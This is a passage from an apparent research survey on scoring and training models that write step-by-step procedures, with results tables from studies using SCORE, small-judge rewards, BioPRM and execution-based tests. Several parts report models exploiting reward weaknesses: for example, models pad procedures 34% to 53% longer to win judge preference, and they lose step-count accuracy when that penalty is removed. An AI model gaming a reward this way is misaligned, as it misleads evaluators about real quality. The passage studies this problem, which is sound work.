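Using a score to train a model exposes the score's weaknesses more than using it only for grading. During training, the model generates many outputs and shifts toward those that score well, including ones that exploit these weaknesses.

Sun and colleagues trained versions of the same eight-billion-parameter model with different rewards. One was trained with SCORE, another with only BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, and a third with SCORE without the penalty for the wrong number of steps.

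| Reward | Right number of steps | Exactly the right sequence of actions | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCORE | 53.0% | 25.5% | 43.6 | 50.0 |
| Similarity metrics | 44.5% | 21.5% | 45.5 | 50.1 |
| SCORE without the step-count penalty | 10.0% | 6.8% | 43.1 | 37.3 |

The model trained on similarity had the highest BLEU score but was worse at producing the right steps in the right order. In the third row, the share of protocols with the right number of steps fell from 53.0% to 10.0%. BLEU fell by only half a point, although ROUGE-L did reflect the change.

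Predictably, a model trained on SCORE does well on step counts and order, which SCORE directly rewards. Nobody tested the protocols in a laboratory. Even the best version matched the reference's sequence only a quarter of the time, although some of the protocols that didn't match may have been valid alternatives.

Chang and colleagues used their small judge as the training reward. After training, the share of procedures that the judge classified as free of critical failures was 10 to 13 percentage points higher.

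| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 30.3% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 27.3% | 37.9% |

Without a reward for staying close to the reference's length, the models wrote procedures 34% to 53% longer than the references and appeared to improve a great deal. Extra length can raise scores because judges tend to prefer longer answers and a longer answer has more chances to mention the required step. The gains in the table come from training with the length reward.

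GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated the trained models higher, so the gains aren't just an artifact of the small judge. Gemini's ratings are stronger evidence than GPT-5's, because the small judge was trained on GPT-5's judgments. The small judge still found a critical failure in more than half of the procedures from all three models.

Further training on the reference texts themselves helped much less, and it did not improve models that could already follow instructions. Chang and colleagues suggest that learning to reproduce one particular text isn't the same as learning to avoid critical failures.

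Another of their experiments supports this. They repeatedly exposed a seven-billion-parameter model to the web pages that some of the references came from. After ten exposures, it could predict those pages almost word for word, and its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) had fallen from 10.4 to 1.4. But the share of valid procedures it wrote for the same tasks rose only from 14.0% to 16.5%.

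Researchers build models like BioPRM to reward individual steps. Shao and colleagues report how well BioPRM detects errors, but not what another model learns from it. Because BioPRM misses half of the unmet conditions, a model trained on its scores could leave many conditions unmet without being penalized.

### Running the procedure

Running a procedure directly tests whether it works, which the methods above only predict, and it needs no reference. A simulator can also show what went wrong. Rahmani and colleagues describe Embodied Agent Interface, a test that runs a model's plans in simulated households and uses the results to label failures as missing, extra or misordered steps. In formal planning, a program can check a plan against a complete description of what each action requires and changes, so different wording or a valid alternative order doesn't affect the result.

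But running the steps reveals only the errors that somebody checks for afterward. If a tester runs MISSING on a trial server and checks only that the new tables exist and the website loads, it passes. If the tester also checks that a backup file exists, MISSING fails but SWAPPED still passes. Only restoring the backup and comparing it with the original data exposes both. Thinking of that test takes the same understanding of the goal as knowing that the backup is critical.

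The result of a run also depends on its conditions. A version that never stops the web server will work on a trial machine that nobody else is using, but it may fail on a live one if a customer places an order during the migration. The programs in Naik's study had to pass only a few test cases each, so some that passed may have been wrong for other inputs.

A company can rehearse a database update on a copy, but running a laboratory protocol uses up materials and days of work, so Shao and colleagues designed their checker for cases where no experimental result is available yet. The sale of an apartment happens only once, so it can't be tested with a trial run.

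Reference instructions have rarely been tested by physically carrying them out either. StepBench draws on 2,920 wikiHow articles. Experts helped write 96.1% of them, but the site's staff had carried out the instructions in only 59.
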